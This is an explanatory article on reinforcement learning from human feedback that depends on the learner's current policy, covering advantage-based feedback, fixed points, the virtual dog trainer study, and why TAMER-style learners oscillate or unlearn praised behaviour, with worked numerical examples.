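# Oscillation and nonconvergence when feedback depends on the learner's current policy

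## Feedback that shifts with the learner's policy

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the learner improves its behavior by trial and error, using numerical scores for what it does. In textbook problems, a given move in a given situation earns the same score on average throughout training. Scores can also come from an automatic judge or from a person, whose praise and scolding are turned into positive and negative numbers. These scores often change with the learner's behavior, so an act that earns a beginner praise may draw criticism once the learner usually does better. A learner that treats each score as a fixed fact about the act can then change its behavior, get different scores because of the change, and change back. Whether its behavior ever settles, and on what, depends on both the scoring and the learning rule.

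### States, actions and value

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has states (the situations the learner can be in), actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward R(s,a) for taking action a in state s. The learner's policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that it takes action a in state s. The task reward is fixed and defines what the trainer wants done, whether or not the learner ever sees it. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so a reward of 10 counts as 10γ if it is one step away and 10γ² if it is two steps away.

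In this example, a delivery cart is at a fork with three exits. The left exit gives a reward of 2 and the middle exit gives 5, and both end the trip. The right exit gives no reward and leads to a gate, where pushing through gives 10, giving up gives 0, and either choice ends the trip. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the cart's policy is to push at the gate 80% of the time.

The value of a state, V^π(s), is the expected discounted total reward from that state onward if the learner follows π. For the gate, this is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The action value, Q^π(s,a), is the same total if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows π. At the fork, the action values are 2 for left, 5 for middle, and 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for right.

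The value of the fork itself depends on how the cart chooses there. If it goes left 60% of the time, middle 30% and right 10%, then V^π(fork) = 1.2 + 1.5 + 0.72 = 3.42. Subtracting this from an action value gives the advantage,

A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s),

which measures how much better an action is than what the policy achieves on average from that state. Suppose the cart improves until it goes left only 10% of the time, middle 30% and right 60%. The fork is now worth 6.02, and every advantage changes.

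| Exit | Action value | Advantage, early policy | Advantage, later policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | −1.42 | −4.02 |
| Middle | 5 | +1.58 | −1.02 |
| Right | 7.2 | +3.78 | +1.18 |

The middle exit pays 5 throughout. Its advantage changes sign because the cart got better.

### From scores to choices

A value-based learner stores a number Q(s,a) for each action in each state and chooses by comparing those numbers. The best-known example is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. After each step it makes the update

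Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) ],

where r is the score just received, s′ is the state the action led to, and α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and one fresh sample. The sample has two parts, the score itself and the discounted value of the best-looking action in the next state. If the cart has already learned that pushing the gate is worth 10, and α is 0.2, its estimate for the right exit climbs from 0 to 1.8, then 3.24, and on toward 9.

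The value climbs to 9 rather than 7.2 because the maximum in the formula is calculated as if the cart will always push. Action values under the current policy change whenever the policy changes, even when the reward is fixed. That alone doesn't harm Q-learning, because its update moves the estimates toward the values of the best possible policy, which stay the same.

A learner can turn its stored estimates into choices in several ways. If the estimates for the left, middle and right exits are 2, 5 and 9, a greedy learner always goes right. An ε-greedy learner makes a small share ε of its choices at random. With ε at 0.1 and the random choices split evenly between the other two exits, it goes right 90% of the time and takes each of the others 5% of the time. A softmax learner makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), where τ is called the temperature. At τ = 2, the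 cart goes left about 3% of the time, middle 12% and right 86%. As τ falls toward zero, the choice becomes greedy.

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the algorithm's estimates of action values converge with probability 1 to those of the best policy. They assumed that the estimates are stored in a table with one entry per state and action, rewards are bounded, every action is tried infinitely often in every state, and learning rates shrink slowly enough to overcome a bad start but fast enough to average out noise. Rewards in their model may be random, but the mean reward "depends only on the state and action".

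The proof relies on that condition because it assumes the recorded rewards are samples from one unchanging process, so their averages approach the true mean rewards. If an action's mean reward changes whenever the policy does, the record mixes rewards from different policies, and its average may not match the mean reward under any single policy.

The guarantee requires scores that stay fixed, but they do not have to be task rewards. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) considers a trainer who has a target policy in mind and gives 1 when the learner's action matches it and 0 otherwise. These scores judge the action without measuring how much good it did. Because the same action in the same state always gets the same score, Q-learning can treat the scores as rewards. It converges to the target policy, since a learner that matches the target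 at every step collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, the largest possible total.

### Putting the policy into the score

Feedback can be written as f(s,a,π), which adds the learner's policy to the inputs of R(s,a). It is policy-dependent when its sign or size for the same action in the same state changes with π. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term and found that people training a virtual dog give this kind of feedback. The paper proposed modeling it as the advantage, f(s,a,π) = A^π(s,a), partly because the advantage reproduces three habits that professional animal trainers deliberately learn. Trainers reduce their praise as a good action becomes routine, as in the fall from +3.78 to +1.18 for the right exit. They scale praise to the size of the improvement. They also reward a mediocre action while it is an improvement, then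 punish it once the animal can do better, as happens with the middle exit. In all three, the trainer scores actions against a baseline, the level of performance that counts as neutral, which here is the learner's own current average.

With such feedback, learning becomes a loop:

policy π → feedback f(s,a,π) → stored estimates Q(s,a) → next policy π′ → feedback f(s,a,π′) → …

To see what the loop can do, suppose the cart's stored estimates for the fork have settled at the early advantages: 3.78 for right, 1.58 for middle and −1.42 for left. The cart now chooses greedily and updates its estimates with α = 0.5, while its behavior at the gate is unchanged. To keep the arithmetic short, let γ = 0 in the cart's update, so that it ignores the future and each estimate is just a running average of the scores for that exit. The trainer still calculates advantages with γ = 0.9.

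The cart goes right. If it always goes right, its average reward equals the reward at the right exit, so the advantage of going right is 0. The estimate for right halves to 1.89, then to about 0.95 on the next trip. That is below the estimate of 1.58 for the middle exit, so the cart switches to the middle. Always taking the middle exit also gives an advantage of 0, so the estimate for middle falls to 0.79. The estimate for right is now higher, at 0.95, and the cart switches back. From then on it alternates between right and middle on every trip, forever, as both estimates shrink toward zero.

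This assumes an idealized trainer whose baseline follows every switch instantly. A real trainer cannot observe the learner's policy and, as MacGlashan and colleagues point out, has to estimate it from the learner's actions, so a human baseline would lag behind the cart.

The cart goes wrong because it reads feedback as a level, treating each score as a sample of what the action is worth, so a 0 for going right lowers an average that stood at 3.78. If it read feedback as a change, an instruction to raise or lower its tendency to take the action, a 0 would mean to leave that tendency as it is. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compare methods that treat the trainer's signal as a right-or-wrong label, a reward function, or an advantage, and note that this choice determines how the same signal alters the policy.

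### Fixed points, and three questions about them

A policy is a fixed point when it chooses only actions that are best under the feedback that this same policy brings about. To put it formally, write q_f^π(s,a) for the expected discounted total of feedback when the learner takes a in s and follows π afterwards, with every score computed for policy π. Then π is a fixed point if, in every state s,

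π(a|s) > 0 only if q_f^π(s,a) = max_b q_f^π(s,b).

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, use the same condition under the name "strongly ratifiable". They adapt it from philosophical decision theory, where one school holds that a decision is rational only if the acts it selects look best given that decision. Their model covers more than a trainer's scores, since both the rewards and the transitions between states may depend on the policy.

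With γ still 0 in the learning, "always right" passes the test for the cart at the fork. Under that policy, the right exit scores 0, the middle exit scores 5 − 7.2 = −2.2, and the left exit scores −5.2. "Always middle" fails because the right exit would score +2.2. No mixture passes either, because the three exits have different action values and a fixed point can mix only actions that tie for best.

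So a fixed point exists for the cart. One is not guaranteed for every kind of feedback, but Bell and colleagues prove that one exists whenever rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy.

A learner may never settle on a fixed point even when one exists. The greedy cart doesn't, although its policy is the fixed point, going right, on every other trip. A few random tries would be enough to make it settle there. If the cart happens to try the middle exit while its policy is to go right, it receives about −2.2, the estimate for middle drops below zero, and its policy remains to go right. The fixed point is then also stable, meaning that the learner returns to it after a small disturbance. For example, a stray score might raise the estimate for middle from −2.2 to −1, but the estimate for right would still be higher, and later tries would lower the estimate for middle again. A learner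 that keeps ε constant never stops its random tries, so strictly it can only settle close to such a policy. More generally, if a value-based learner's policy converges, its estimates become accurate, and its choices become greedy in the limit, then the policy it converges to must be a fixed point in the states it keeps visiting. Otherwise some other action would eventually have a higher estimate, and the learner would switch to it.

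A learner that converges can still converge to a policy that is not the best one. Bell and colleagues describe self-driving cars among human drivers who have learned how those cars behave. On any one occasion, the car does better by yielding. But drivers who know that the car always yields will cut in front of it, which makes always yielding a bad policy. In a simplified version, let p be the probability that the car holds its lane. The average reward is 10p for holding the lane and 5 + 10p for yielding. Yielding is better by 5 whatever p is, so the only fixed point is to yield always, which earns 5. Always holding the lane is the best policy and would earn 10, but it is not a fixed point, so a learner that compares actions one at a time cannot settle on it.

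For the cart, the fixed point is the policy that earns the most task reward at the fork. This holds for advantage feedback in this small example, and it would have to be shown separately for other kinds of feedback.

### Oscillation, circling and noise

Policy oscillation is repeated switching between policies during training. To someone watching from outside it can look like two other things.

A learner can move in circles under a single unchanging policy. This happens when the feedback contains a positive cycle, a sequence of actions that returns to its starting state with a net gain. A cart that earned more praise than blame on each lap of the block could keep lapping without its policy ever changing. Freezing the learner by setting α to 0 distinguishes this circling from switching between policies. The circling continues because the policy that produces it is still in place, whereas a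 cart that had been switching repeats whichever choice it ranked highest when learning stopped.

The other is ordinary noise. An ε-greedy cart sometimes takes an exit other than the one with the highest estimate, even when the ranking of the estimates hasn't changed. Random variation in the scores can also change which of two nearly equal estimates is higher. With a constant α this never quite stops, because the latest score always carries the same weight. A smaller α reduces this switching, but it does not stop the alternation at the fork, where the scores contain no randomness. With α = 0.1 the first switch there comes on the tenth trip instead of the third, and the alternation then continues as before.

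Real oscillation can also occur when the feedback is fixed, so it does not prove that the feedback is changing. Learners that face too many states for a lookup table store approximate values, so an update for one action also shifts the estimates for others. This can keep a policy switching even under a fixed reward. According to *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020), Gordon first observed the effect in 1996, in an ε-greedy learner using Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning. The cart keeps a separate entry for each exit, so approximation cannot explain its switching. In a large neural network, both causes can contribute, and telling them apart requires a comparison run in which the scores stay fixed while the policy changes.

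## The virtual dog study: trainers judge an action against earlier behavior

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's feedback depends on the learner's policy by keeping the action fixed and varying the learner's earlier behavior.

In several earlier studies, trainers gave less feedback as training went on. They may have been judging the learner against its own improving behavior, but they may also have been getting tired. The researchers therefore tested whether trainers would praise or scold the same action depending on what the learner had done before, which tiredness would not explain well.

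### One step, three histories

The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and asked each to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without touching green ones. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020), a dissertation by one of the study's authors, describes the grid as two rows of five cells. The dog started in the second cell of the bottom row, and the goal was at the right-hand end of that row, with two cells of grass between them.

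The instructions described the dog as bad, alright or good as a result of earlier training, and participants watched examples before they began. A "bad" dog walked straight across the grass and arrived in three steps. A "good" dog went up, along the top row and down again, arriving in five. An "alright" dog first moved left, away from the goal, then went up and around, staying off the grass but taking seven steps.

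After every step, the participant set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to treats, with scolding and praise in between. The researchers coded the answers from −50 to 50, with "Do Nothing" at zero, and the slider started at zero each time.

Training lasted three episodes, each a walk from the start to the goal. The dog did not learn from the feedback, because the researchers had programmed every move in advance. In the first two episodes its behavior was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's randomly assigned group. In the third episode every dog took the alright route. All participants therefore saw the dog take the same first step, left from the same cell, and the researchers measured the feedback they gave for that step.

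| Group | Route in episodes 1 and 2 | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05, one-sided |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05, one-sided |

The tests against zero are Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which use the ranks of the answers instead of their sizes. The three groups differed in a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares several groups at once (p < 0.01). In pairwise comparisons corrected for multiple testing, the improving group differed from each of the others (p < 0.01 for both), while the steady and degrading groups did not differ detectably.

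The difference between groups is better supported than the change of sign. A two-sided test of the improving group's answers would give a p-value of about 0.09, and a mean so far below the median implies that some people in that group gave the step strongly negative feedback. The paper does not report the number of participants, but the spreads and test statistics suggest perhaps 15 to 20 per group. Even so, the three groups gave different answers, when they should have given similar ones if feedback depended only on the state and the action.

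The result also indicates that people used the dog's earlier behavior as the baseline. The step would score zero in every group if measured against the dog's new policy of always going left, just as the cart's right exit did once the cart always took it. People's praise in the improving group makes sense only if they were still comparing the dog with what it did in the first two episodes. Wang compares this to school grades, where a B pleases a student who usually gets Cs and disappoints one who usually gets an A+.

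### Three schedules from animal training

Behavior analysts, who study how consequences such as rewards change behavior, teach the three habits of animal trainers as schedules of feedback. In an earlier version of their paper, MacGlashan and colleagues explain why each schedule is useful and derive it from the advantage.

The tapering of praise goes by the name of diminishing returns. Suppose the learner takes action a with probability p, and its other choices are worth Q_other on average. Then the value of the state is pQ(a) + (1 − p)Q_other, and

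A(a) = Q(a) − V = (1 − p)(Q(a) − Q_other).

If the action values stay the same, praise for an action shrinks in proportion to how often the learner still does something else. It reaches zero when the learner always takes that action (p = 1). The trainer gradually has less to do and never has to announce that training is over.

Differential feedback, which scales praise to the size of the improvement, follows from defining the advantage as a difference in value. The learner can use it to identify the most urgent corrections.

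The researchers use "policy shaping" to mean praising a partial step and then punishing it after the learner has made the improvement. Feedback based on the advantage produces this pattern. Suppose three actions have values Q(a₁) < Q(a₂) < Q(a₃). While the learner almost always chooses a₁, the advantage of a₂ is about Q(a₂) − Q(a₁), which is positive. Once the learner almost always chooses a₃, the advantage of a₂ is about Q(a₂) − Q(a₃), which is negative. The sign changes when the average value of the learner's actions passes Q(a₂). This lets a trainer point the learner in a useful direction at every stage, even when there are far too many policies for the learner to search for the best one.

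The derivation leaves out the stage in between, when the learner almost always chooses a₂ and the advantage of a₂ is therefore about zero. A trainer who follows the schedule as the researchers define it would already be punishing a₂ at this stage, because the learner has moved on from a₁ and should now improve further. The steady group in the dog study was at this stage.

### How well the advantage fits the dog data

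Suppose that each step has a reward of −1, each cell of grass adds a further −10, and the dog always finishes the route it starts. Starting to the right then has a value of −23, starting to the left −7, and starting upward −5. The exact advantage of starting to the left, relative to the dog's earlier behavior, is −7 − (−23) = +16 in the improving group, 0 in the steady group and −2 in the degrading group. Other rewards would change the sizes but not the signs, as long as the good route is better than the alright route and the alright route is better than the bad one.

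Only the improving group clearly fits the prediction. The steady group should have averaged near zero but averaged −18.3, even though the slider started at zero and could be left there. The degrading group should have been the harshest, but its mean was 7.5 points higher than the steady group's. That gap could easily be due to chance, since the groups were small and the standard deviations were above 20, but the predicted drop did not appear.

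The steady group's answers look more like policy shaping as trainers practice it, where the dog must do better than it already does to earn a reward. Wang suggests a less deliberate cause, which is that trainers who see the same performance for a long time may become disappointed and stop rewarding it, or begin to punish it. Under either explanation, the neutral point lies between the dog's usual behavior and the behavior the trainer wants. In the example above, a baseline halfway between the earlier route and the best route gives +7, −1 and −2, the right sign for all three groups. But this baseline was chosen to fit three known means, so the match is weak evidence for it.

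With a baseline of this kind, a dog that always takes the alright route would keep getting scolded, which would give it a reason to leave that route. An exact advantage would give the dog zero feedback. Wang concedes that the advantage cannot perfectly represent human feedback, which is "richer and sometimes unpredictable", but the simulations in the 2017 paper use the exact advantage.

### Praise for a dog that already knows the task

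The dog study did not test a dog that kept acting correctly. For such a dog, the exact advantage is zero for every correct step and zero or negative for any other step. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) had already collected data on this case in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*. In their second experiment, 37 people each trained one virtual dog over eight "game days" to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. The dog's moves were again the same for everyone. Its error rate was 100% on days 1 and 2, 45% on day 3, 10% on days 4 and 5, and zero on days 6 and 7, and on day 8 it walked in a loop.

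*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reanalyzed data from the same 37 people. It estimated that praise for correct steps before the last one fell by about 0.034 a day from day 3 to day 8, on a scale from −1 to 1, but stayed positive throughout and was still about 0.65 on the final day.

Two perfect days may be too few for praise to disappear, so they ran the experiment again with 41 new trainers and a dog that made no mistakes for seven days in a row. Praise fell by about 0.047 a day and was still about 0.43 on day 12. At that rate, it would have reached zero about nine days later.

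The remaining praise matters to a learner that treats the amount of feedback as an action's value. The greedy cart abandoned the right exit when its estimate there fell below the 1.58 stored for the middle exit. If praise for the right exit had stayed above 1.58, the estimate would have too, and the cart would not have switched. The trainers' feedback allows a rough comparison. On the scale from −1 to 1, the alright step in the improving group earned a mean of about 0.20 and a median of 0.48, and a fully trained dog still earned 0.43 for a correct step. A learner that had stored the mean for the alright step would keep taking the correct step, while one that had stored the median would return to the alright step, at least until someone scolded it. These figures come from different tasks, and praise for the trained dog was still falling, so the remaining praise may only postpone the switch.

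### Do trainers know how good the learner is?

In the 2015 experiment, people rated the dog's ability after each day, and their ratings closely followed its true rate of correct choices, with a mean correlation of 0.93 (0.95 in the 2019 analysis). How well they judged improvement since the day before is less certain. Ho and colleagues first reported a correlation of 0.85 with the true change, but the 2019 analysis of the same people found 0.44. The advantage depends on the learner's current level, which people tracked well.

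The baseline could still be misplaced despite the high correlation, because a constant error doesn't affect a correlation. If every trainer rated the dog 20 points too low every day, the correlation would be the same, but the zero point of the feedback, which separates praise from scolding, would shift. The dog in this experiment also improved almost steadily, which made its progress easy to follow.

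People also don't necessarily use what they know about the learner when they give feedback. In another experiment, Ho and colleagues had 180 people train virtual dogs that actually learned, each using one of six algorithms. Some algorithms treated feedback as a signal of which actions were correct, and people could teach these dogs the whole task. The others chose actions to maximize praise, and these dogs often stayed on the path without entering the house. If feedback reflected an advantage, people would praise a correct step more when the dog took it less reliably. But the two kinds of dog got about the same praise for correct steps along the path (p = 0.86), and the trend over the days did not differ detectably. Among the praise-maximizing dogs, those that planned ahead were harder to teach than those that learned by trial and error, and they received slightly more praise, as an advantage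 predicts.

The study supports policy dependence most strongly where the dogs' earlier behavior differed sharply and visibly, and much less strongly where trainers would have had to adjust their praise to modest differences between learners.

### Trainer fatigue

The decline in praise in Ho and colleagues' experiments could still come from the trainers' boredom. In the longer experiment, the dog behaved perfectly from day 5 to day 11. If the baseline had kept up with the dog's behavior, praise would have fallen to zero by about day 5 and stayed there. Instead, praise declined slowly and steadily, which would fit a baseline that catches up gradually. It would also fit trainers who are losing interest, or who deliberately "wean" the dog off rewards, as Ho and colleagues suggest some do.

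A good way to distinguish these explanations is to make a trained learner perform worse and see whether feedback recovers. If feedback declined because trainers were bored, we wouldn't expect it to recover. The dog in the longer experiment got worse on day 13, but the published analysis of praise ends at day 12.

*How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) reports a related test of how often trainers give feedback. People taught a program to play the computer game Tetris by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. For one group, the program chose worse moves whenever its trainer's feedback became less frequent. For another, it always played the move it predicted the trainer would rate highest. Across all participants, the frequency of feedback did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers then looked only at trainers whose programs had learned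 to play reasonably well, since a deliberately bad move is hard to notice in a program that plays badly anyway. Among these trainers, the 10 whose programs chose worse moves on purpose gave more frequent feedback than the 16 in the other group, but the difference was marginal (p < 0.1). This weakly supports the view that feedback depends on the learner's behavior. Knox and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people teaching a robot changed how they spoke to it depending on its past performance.

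Fatigue explains the 2017 dog study less well. The task was short, and a tired participant could have left the slider at zero, whereas the steady group moved it well into the negative range. However, the routes differed in length. Before the step that counted, the improving group had rated 6 steps, the degrading group 10, and the steady group 14, and the groups' mean ratings for that step fall in the same order. Growing impatience could produce that pattern, although eight extra ratings seem too few to turn praise into scolding. Repeating the experiment with routes of equal length would settle the question.

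### Work since 2017

No direct replication of the three-group experiment appears to have been published as of late 2026. Tests with human trainers are also scarce in preference-based reinforcement learning, where people compare or rate a learner's behavior. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review which found that fewer than half of the algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested with human participants other than the authors. The 2026 paper adds a study with eight people, each of whom used between 4 and 12 rating levels.

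*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) examines whether users can tell that their feedback has improved a policy, a question it describes as less studied than how learners use feedback. A trainer who cannot tell would have trouble moving the baseline at the right time. The timing may also matter for the learner. Bahrpeyma's review of rewards that change during training, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes the relationship between the speed of these changes and the learner's stability as unresolved.

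Other researchers have built on the 2017 result without testing it again. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) cites it, among other work, as evidence that people rate behavior relative to their expectations. The paper uses that idea to generate artificial ratings, which measure how far a stretch of behavior falls short of what an expert model would achieve. Because the expert stays the same while the learner improves, the same behavior keeps the same expected rating throughout training. These ratings therefore leave out the moving baseline that the dog study found in people.

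## The robot that stopped a behavior after being praised for it

When a learner treats praise as a measure of how good an action is, weak praise can undo what strong praise taught. MacGlashan and colleagues deliberately produced this effect with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder with an orange top.

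The trainer, one of the researchers, first showed the robot the ball alone and used many quick button presses to reward it for staying. Then the trainer showed it the cylinder alone and taught it to drive forward. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded it once for staying, and it drove forward.

The robot was using TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. As Knox and Stone (2009) explain in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, a TAMER learner predicts how much reward the trainer will give for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. After a reward, it corrects the prediction for the action it took:

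new prediction = old prediction + step size × (reward − old prediction).

A positive reward can make a robot stop the behavior it was rewarded for if the reward is smaller than the robot predicted. Suppose the robot predicts 4 for staying and 2 for driving forward, and the step size is 0.8. It stays and gets a single reward of 1. The prediction for staying becomes 4 + 0.8 × (1 − 4) = 1.6, which is below 2, so the robot drives forward.

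A step size of 0.8 is large. At 0.1, it would take 11 of these weak rewards to bring the prediction below 2. But one button press could count many times on this robot. It chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and TAMER spread each press over the roughly 18 actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, to allow for human reaction time. Quick presses overlap and add up, so by pressing fast, the trainer also taught the robot to predict more reward than a single press could deliver.

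The researchers designed this scenario to expose the problem. They write that the failure happened consistently but don't report how many runs they did, so the scenario shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is in ordinary training. The failure also depends on how the learner stores feedback. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal had already taught five behaviors to a larger robot, Nexi, with a version of TAMER that averaged the feedback from similar past examples. After 100 examples of an action, it would average the nearest 10. If nine of those had a reward of 4 and the newest had 1, the average would fall only to 3.7 (ignoring a small correction for distance), and the robot would have stayed.

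### Reading praise as a level or as a change

Let x be the number a learner stores for an action, f the feedback and α the step size. A learner that reads feedback as a level, as TAMER does, uses

x ← x + α(f − x).

A learner that reads feedback as a change uses

x ← x + αf.

With the numbers above, the second rule raises the value for staying from 4 to 4.8, and the robot stays where it is. *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2021) describes both kinds of update. Value-based methods move an estimate toward a target. Actor-critic methods keep a separate preference for each action and add a signal to it, so a positive signal always makes the action more likely. COACH, the method MacGlashan and colleagues developed, is an actor-critic method.

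A learner that treats feedback as a level takes its own current prediction as the neutral point, rather than 0, which is neutral when feedback is treated as a change. If the trainer has already judged the action against what the learner usually does, the learner subtracts an expectation a second time, and ordinary praise for a well-established habit counts as negative feedback.

Animals show a related effect, which psychologists call overexpectation. Suppose an animal learns separately that a tone and a light each predict food. If it then gets the tone and the light together, followed by the same amount of food as before, it later responds less to each, although food has followed every time. The usual explanation is that the two predictions add up to more food than arrives.

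TAMER's update would be correct if the trainer always used the same scale. According to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), TAMER treats feedback as roughly the value of an action under a fixed policy that the trainer has in mind. On that assumption, a reward of 1 after several rewards of 4 is evidence that staying is worth less than it seemed, so the learner should lower its estimate. Knox and Stone ask only that the predictions rank the actions in each state as the trainer would, even if the predicted values are inaccurate, but on the TurtleBot the ranking was wrong too.

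### Forgetting in the "alternate" task

The same paper compares TAMER and COACH on five behaviors. In the "alternate" task, the robot had to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to approach the ball and turn away when it got close, then to do the same with the cylinder. With COACH, the robot moved back and forth between the two once both were in view. With TAMER, it lost part of the ball behavior while learning the cylinder behavior, and it drifted off course when it should have returned to the ball.

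COACH learned all five behaviors, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three that the trainer taught in one stage: following the ball, hiding from it, and keeping a distance. Even for these, the trainer had to repeat earlier feedback after teaching the robot something new. TAMER's other failure had a different cause. TAMER can credit only the last moments before a reward, but the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then gave one large reward for the whole approach.

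MacGlashan and colleagues believe that TAMER forgets because new feedback in a similar situation changes what the learner predicts for the old one. That is plausible, but the "alternate" task cannot show that a shift in the trainer's standards caused the forgetting. The robot calculated its predictions for all situations with one formula, and that formula included a term for each action that applied whatever was in view. Feedback for turning near the cylinder could therefore have changed the prediction for turning near the ball, even if the trainer's standards never changed. A simpler example, with a separate number for each action, rules out this explanation.

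### An example with three actions

The following hypothetical example does not come from any of the studies. There is one state, and the learner's actions don't affect what happens later. The learner can take action A, B or C, which have task rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, respectively. The trainer wants A.

The learner reads feedback as a level, with a step size of 0.5. It takes the action with the highest estimate, which we can call its habit, except when it occasionally tries something else. The trainer gives the advantage over the habit, which is the task reward of the action minus the task reward of the habit:

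| Current habit | Feedback for A | Feedback for B | Feedback for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 |
| A | 0 | −0.4 | −1 |

All estimates start at 0, and the learner starts with C as its habit. It tries B, then tries A two steps later, and otherwise follows its habit:

| Step | Habit | Action taken | Feedback | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
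| 1 | C | B (a try) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | B | B | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 3 | B | A (a try) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 4 | A | A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 5 | B | B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 6 | A | A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 7 | B | B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0375 |

From step 4 on, the learner alternates between A and B forever. Both estimates halve every two steps, but which one is larger keeps changing. The average task reward is 0.8, when it could be 1. The trainer sees the learner find the right action, drop it, and find it again, although the trainer has never criticized it.

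The delivery cart alternated between two exits in the same way, but it is easier to see here where the estimates came from. In every row of the feedback table, A scores 0.4 more than B, so a learner that compared the two under any single habit would rank them correctly. But this learner's estimate for B comes from the 0.6 that B earned when the habit was C, while its estimate for A comes from the 0.4 that A earned when the habit was B. B scored higher because it was compared with C, while A was compared with B, which is a better action than C.

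After those two tries, every score is 0, so the learner keeps halving whichever estimate is higher. As with the cart, the right policy is a fixed point that the learner reaches on every second step and then leaves.

Knox, Fasel and Stone, who worked on TAMER, had expected trainers' standards to change. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (2009) gives the example of an owner who first rewards a dog for walking up to a wall and later only for touching it. It also cites Cobot, a program in a text-based virtual world, whose users gave it less and less feedback even as it learned what they liked. The paper concludes that designers should choose learning rules that can adapt as feedback changes, for example by giving more weight to recent feedback.

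In the example, a step size of 0.5 gives recent feedback a lot of weight, but that isn't enough because each score updates only the action the learner has just taken. The estimate for the other action doesn't change, even when the comparison behind it is outdated.

Giving all feedback equal weight is slightly worse. Every repeat adds 0, so B's scores always add up to 0.6 and A's to 0.4. The two averages stay level only if the learner takes B three times for every two times it takes A, so it chooses B, the worse action, 60% of the time.

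### Two ways to stop the alternation

As with the cart, trying the worse action once while the better one is the habit can be enough to keep the learner on the better one. Suppose the learner tries B right after step 3, when its estimates are 0.2 for A and 0.15 for B. The trainer gives −0.4, and the estimate for B drops to −0.125. The estimate for A will shrink toward 0 but never fall below it, so A remains the habit.

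The effect of trying an action depends on which action is the habit at the time. Trying A while B is the habit earns another 0.4, which gives A the highest value for a while without lowering B's. Suppose the learner makes 10% of its choices at random, split evenly between the two actions that aren't the habit. While its habit alternates between A and B, it will try B while A is the habit on about one step in 40, so it should usually settle within a few dozen steps.

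Knox and Stone found that TAMER worked well without random tries. Their explanation is that a good trainer will punish an unwanted action until the learner's prediction for it falls below its prediction for another action. But the trainer in the example never punishes B when B is the habit, because B is then no worse than usual. People may punish a habit anyway. In the dog study, the steady group scolded the dog for a mediocre step it had been taking all along, and feedback like that would drive the learner away from B.

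The second solution is to add feedback instead of averaging it. With the same step size of 0.5, the first try of B raises its number to 0.3, and repeating B leaves it there. The first try of A raises its number to 0.2, and the second raises it to 0.4, so A now has the highest number. Repeating A then adds 0, while any further try of B subtracts 0.2 from B's number. A needs two tries because the praise B earned against C still counts, but that praise is a fixed amount that A can overtake.

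Adding has a drawback, because nothing limits the total. A trainer who keeps praising an established habit keeps strengthening it, and it may then take a lot of criticism to reverse. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained learners in the video game Minecraft and found that the original version of COACH sometimes got stuck repeating a single action, which no amount of feedback could change. They suspect the cause was the direct mapping from complex images to a few actions, so this may not be a general problem with adding.

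### Slow trainers, silent trainers and faint praise

This alternation, like the cart's, depends on a trainer whose baseline follows every switch instantly. Suppose the trainer instead compares each action with the one the learner took just before. The first four steps are the same. At step 5 the learner switches back to B, and the trainer, who has just seen A, gives −0.4. The estimate for B falls to −0.125. The learner returns to A, gets 0.4 for the improvement, and then keeps taking A, so it relapses only once.

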